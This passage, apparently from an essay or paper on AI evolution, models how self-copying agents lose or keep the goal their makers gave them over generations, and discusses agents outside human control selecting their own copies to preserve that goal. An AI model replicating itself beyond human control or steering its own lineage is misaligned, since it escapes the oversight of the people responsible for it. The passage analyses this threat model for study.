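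An original goal can disappear in the same way as a habit. Suppose all agents start with the goal their makers gave them, and 2% of copies lose it in each generation through careless edits to their notes. If the goal has no effect on copying, 13% of agents still have it after 100 generations, or about a year at the pace that Zhou and Freeman's estimate implies. If pursuing the goal reduces the number of copies an agent makes by 5%, only 0.3% still have it. If the goal brings in money that pays for 5% more copies, 59% still have it, and the share settles at 58%, the figure that Eigen's two-class formula gives for σ = 1.05 and Q = 0.98. A modest copying advantage can therefore keep a goal from dying out, though about two in five agents still lack it.

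Capable agents could also do the selecting themselves. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI systems outside human control might plan their own evolution by explicit standards rather than leave it to blind selection. An agent that discarded every copy lacking its original goal could keep that goal in its lineage even if the goal did not help the agent copy itself. But a copy could lose this check, just as it could lose a checksum, and lineages without the check might then spread faster.
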